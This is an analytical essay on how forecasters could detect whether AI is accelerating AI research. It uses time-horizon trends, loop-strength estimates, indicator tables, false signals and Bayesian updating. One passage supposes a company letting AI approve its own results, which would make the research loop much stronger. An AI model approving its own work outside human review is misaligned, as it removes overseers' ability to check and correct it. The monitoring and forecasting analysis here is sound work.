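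The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved at a constant rate would appear to jump through the easier range and then slow down, entirely because of the scale.

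Errors in the human task times do less harm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and mean that horizons have been doubling faster than the chart suggests.

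*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months by November 2026. These figures equal 1.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year. The pace has nearly doubled in three moderate steps, which fits gradual acceleration better than a jump. But METR changed its tasks during this period, and each figure is an average that could hide a short burst.

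### Removing growth in chips and staff

Part of any rise in capability comes from new chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by adding up the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on people and the rest on computing, and in one year its staff doubles and its computing power triples. Effort then grows about 2.6-fold. If returns to research are 1, algorithmic efficiency would also grow 2.6-fold without better AI. If it actually grows fourfold, about 30 percent of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, could be attributed to better AI.

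That remainder depends heavily on the estimate of returns. With returns of 1.3, chips and staff alone would bring 3.5-fold growth, leaving a remainder of only about 10 percent. The estimate also has to come from years before AI helped much, because a forecaster who divides this year's growth in efficiency by this year's growth in staff and chips has already assumed that those inputs explain all of the growth.

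The forecaster could use total research spending instead of the separate inputs, but would have to adjust it for changing prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

### How long it takes to tell a kink from a curve

The next step is to compare a broken line with a smooth curve. To see how much data this takes, suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year until a known date and by 29 points a year afterwards. The alternative is a smooth curve that steepens throughout. Each has three adjustable numbers, so neither is more flexible.

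If the record covers equal time before and after the bend, the best-fitting curve stays close to the broken line. Over three years, the two differ by about two points at the bend and typically by less than one point elsewhere. The table shows how long after the bend the scores would typically favour the right description by 20 to 1, assuming the company produces ten comparable models a year.

| Random error in each score (standard deviation) | Wait to show that the pace rose | Wait to tell a kink from a curve |
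|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 points | 8 months | 20 months |
| 3 points | 10 months | 26 months |

With an error of two points, a forecaster needs about 34 models to tell a sharp bend from a gradual curve, half of them from after the bend. Over any given period, telling the two apart takes 16 times as many models as showing that the pace rose at all. The wait would probably be longer in practice, because nobody knows the date of the bend in advance and models that take the same tests share some errors. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superintelligence arrives only nine months after the first superhuman AI researcher, so the answer could come too late.

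Even a clear, sudden change in the slope of the capability trend would not establish that AI had crossed a threshold into self-amplification, since new chips or a new training method can also cause one.

### Following the loop from one generation to the next

Burtsev concludes that finding a threshold in the loop requires estimates of feedback and rising difficulty over successive development cycles. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) offers a practical way to divide up this task by splitting the loop into three stages. Higher capability supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort raises capability again. The strength of the loop is the combined effect of these stages.

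The next table applies this to two hypothetical generations of models. It assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven index points, as estimated earlier, that labour has an exponent of 0.55, and that returns to research are 1.3.

| Stage | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour after a gain of seven index points | 2.5 times as much | 4 times as much |
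| Total research effort | 1.7 times as much | 2.1 times as much |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.9 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| Further gain in index points | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Loop strength | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Measuring each stage separately also shows where the evidence is weak. After METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage's strength a lot, but his estimates of the second and third only slightly. A doubled pace rules out the view that scarce chips already stop extra labour from helping, but chips could still become a bottleneck later. His argument assumes that growth in computing power had not sped up, which Tadepalli questions.

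He adds that people who doubt AI's part in the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage instead, since something made progress faster. That follows if the cause lasts. But if Anthropic was catching up on a known training method, the gain is weak evidence of how much the next round of effort will bring.

A forecaster can check whether a bottleneck is tightening by comparing uplift with the pace of research. Suppose uplift rises from 3 to 6, but research speeds up only from 1.8 to 2.0 times its old pace. Doubling labour has then increased the pace by 11 percent, where Tadepalli's formula would predict 46 percent, so something other than labour is limiting the research.

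METR's capability update of November 2026 suggests that human judgement could be one such bottleneck. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and according to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

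These results seem to conflict with *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts. This is probably because research judgement consists of several abilities that improve at different times. A forecaster should therefore track more than one of them, and be wary of any single test that seems to show humans losing their last advantage.

### The indicators and what each position predicts

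The table shows what a forecaster would expect under each position. The last column covers acceleration from other causes, such as more chips or a new training method devised by people.

| Indicator | Sharp threshold | Gradual acceleration | Threshold without a visible jump | Cause other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift per ECI point | Low, then several times higher within a generation or two | Rises slowly | Rises smoothly past the self-sustaining level | Unchanged |
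| Progress at fixed compute | Near the old trend, then leaps | Speeds up a little each year, or levels off | Hardly changes at the crossing, may speed up later | Unchanged if the cause is chips; a temporary burst if it is a new method |
| Time between generations | Falls abruptly | Shortens by degrees | No sudden change at the crossing | Shortens only while chips or staff grow faster |
| Share of advances originated by AI | Small, then nearly all | Spends years in between | Rises steadily, and people may still contribute at the crossing | Flat while progress speeds up |
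| Share of research compute spent on inference | Leaps at full automation | Rises along with uplift | Rises steadily | Flat, or rises without more discoveries |
| Spread across laboratories | One company may pull far ahead | Rivals stay close | Laboratories may speed up together through shared ideas | Follows the chips, or closes as rivals copy the method |

Inference means running finished models, here as researchers. The time between generations also limits how fast a lead can grow at any given loop strength.

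The gradual and hidden-threshold columns are nearly the same in several rows. The best way to tell them apart is to measure uplift per ECI point and combine it with an estimate of returns to research. A sharp threshold is easier to recognise, but mostly after it has been crossed. Before then, readings would be low, as they would be with a weak loop.

Most of these indicators resemble measures that researchers have already proposed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 metrics, including staff surveys, trials that compare people with and without AI, yearly gains in compute efficiency and the division of computing power among research activities. It recommends using several together because each has flaws. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produces.

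| Indicator | What a company could report | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift per ECI point | Trials with older and newer models | Staff estimates and figures on code output |
| Progress at fixed compute | Training computation for every model since 2024 | Estimates that range from threefold to tenfold a year |
| Time between generations | The date staff first used each model | Release dates |
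| Share of advances originated by AI | The origin of each improvement kept in a later model | Anthropic's figures on code written by AI |
| Share of research compute spent on inference | The share itself, every quarter | How fast OpenAI's use of coding models grew |
| Spread across laboratories | Index scores for unreleased models | Index scores for released models |

Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate two of their metrics, the number of AI researchers and the division of computing power, from public sources. A falling headcount would suggest automation, but it would be a late sign, because a company whose researchers become more productive at first has reason to hire more of them.

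They suggest reporting sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A total would hide the differences between laboratories, and the figures can be hard to interpret even with direct access, as METR found at Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some measures of AI use and productivity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has said what values would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, which changes later than its inputs. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR asked for more leading indicators and objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

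### False signals

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" on tasks that small language models failed almost completely and larger ones succeeded at. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, raising its accuracy per digit from 60 to 90 percent raises its score from 8 to 59 percent. With partial credit for each correct digit, the improvement looks smooth.

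Such jumps can still matter, because a single mistake can also ruin a long research project. But a forecaster who tracks accuracy on each step can predict the jump.

Saturated tests are a problem for Anthropic's index, and they also make time horizons very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress, from about five months behind the central estimate to about ten months ahead of it. METR's newer tasks can measure longer horizons, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

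Benchmarks can also overstate progress on the work they are meant to represent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, which suggests that AI's usefulness in research was growing more slowly than the benchmarks implied. A constant gap would not affect the measured rate of acceleration.

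Changes in how long companies wait to release their models can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 29 points a year. If the release delay grows by three months over one year, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, or about 22 points. If the delay shrinks back over the next year, the public sees fifteen months of progress, or about 36 points. The pace seems to rise by two-thirds, although the company's internal pace hasn't changed.

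Combining data from several companies can create the appearance of acceleration too. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue grows three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increases, growth in their combined revenue rises towards tenfold, even if neither company's growth rate changes. The same can happen with capability records. If one company starts behind but improves faster, the best score in the field rises more steeply once that company takes the lead, even if each company improves at a constant rate. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting a trend to each company separately.

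### Slower recovery from shocks

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or fishery is about to collapse. In a 2009 review, Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained that a system often recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. Its fluctuations may also grow, and each measurement may resemble the previous one more closely.

Burtsev's equations imply a similar slowdown near a loop strength of one. Suppose a laboratory loses its AI agents for a month and falls behind the path it would have followed. If the loop strength is below one, the laboratory then catches up because the easy discoveries it missed are still available. At best, each development cycle multiplies the gap by the loop strength, so the gap halves in one cycle at 0.5, in about three at 0.8 and in nearly seven at 0.9. Above a loop strength of one, the gap grows.

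This signal is probably too faint to use. If the interruption sets the laboratory back four index points, the remaining gap after two cycles is 2.6 points at a loop strength of 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.9. A random error of two points in each score would hide that difference. The forecaster would also need to know what the laboratory would have achieved without the interruption.

Detecting a rise in the correlation between successive measurements takes even longer. In a simple version of the model, the correlation between one departure from the trend and the next is about equal to the loop strength. Reliably telling a loop strength of 0.7 from one of 0.9 would take roughly 36 cycles, or eighteen years if each lasts six months. An ecologist can sample a lake every day, but AI companies produce only a few generations of models a year.

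A company could create more shocks by withdrawing agents from randomly chosen teams. This would miss the part of the loop that runs through the next model, because all the teams share that model. Slower recovery from shocks would also give no warning if a sudden decision, such as letting AI approve its own results, made the loop much stronger all at once.

### Updating on one reading

A second illustrative example shows how much one good measurement should change a forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a company runs an experiment before full automation and finds a loop strength of 1.1. The forecaster initially considers the three positions equally likely and assumes that they imply loop strengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 at this stage, each with a standard deviation of 0.3.

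If the experiment's error is also 0.3, the relative chances of a reading near 1.1 are 0.26, 0.64 and 0.97. Dividing each by their sum gives the new beliefs. The last column shows the same calculation for a much more precise experiment.

| Position | Predicted loop strength | Belief before | Belief after, error of 0.3 | Belief after, error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | 0.4 | 33% | 14% | 6% |
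| Gradual acceleration | 0.7 | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| Threshold without a visible jump | 1.0 | 33% | 52% | 64% |

Measuring more precisely helps surprisingly little, because the predictions are still vague. If proponents of each position also predicted loop strength to within 0.1, the same precise measurement would raise belief in the third position to about 98 percent. Proponents could therefore contribute as much as experimenters by stating in advance what loop strength they expect at each level of automation.

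By the same reasoning, the 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic should move a forecaster only slightly between the three positions, because all of them allow AI to speed up research before full automation. It is mainly evidence against the view that AI would contribute very little by now.

### What forecasters have predicted

In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts reportedly gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent. If Anthropic's current pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would have to rise by a further 58 percent to reach three times. Both estimates now look low, although one company's pace on well-specified tasks may differ from the whole field's.

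Other forecasts have also proved too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November, the best models had time horizons of about a working week, though these were measured on revised tasks.

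Later forecasts are mostly about when AI will do the research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. A forecaster can't use such dates to distinguish between the three positions, because all three are compatible with early automation.

METR's findings strongly persuaded Davidson that full automation will come sooner, but only moderately persuaded him that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which he thinks "still could go either way". Forecasting contests could include a question about this later acceleration that companies can answer: if AI replaces nearly all of a company's researchers, will algorithmic efficiency grow faster in the second year than in the first, after allowing for new chips?
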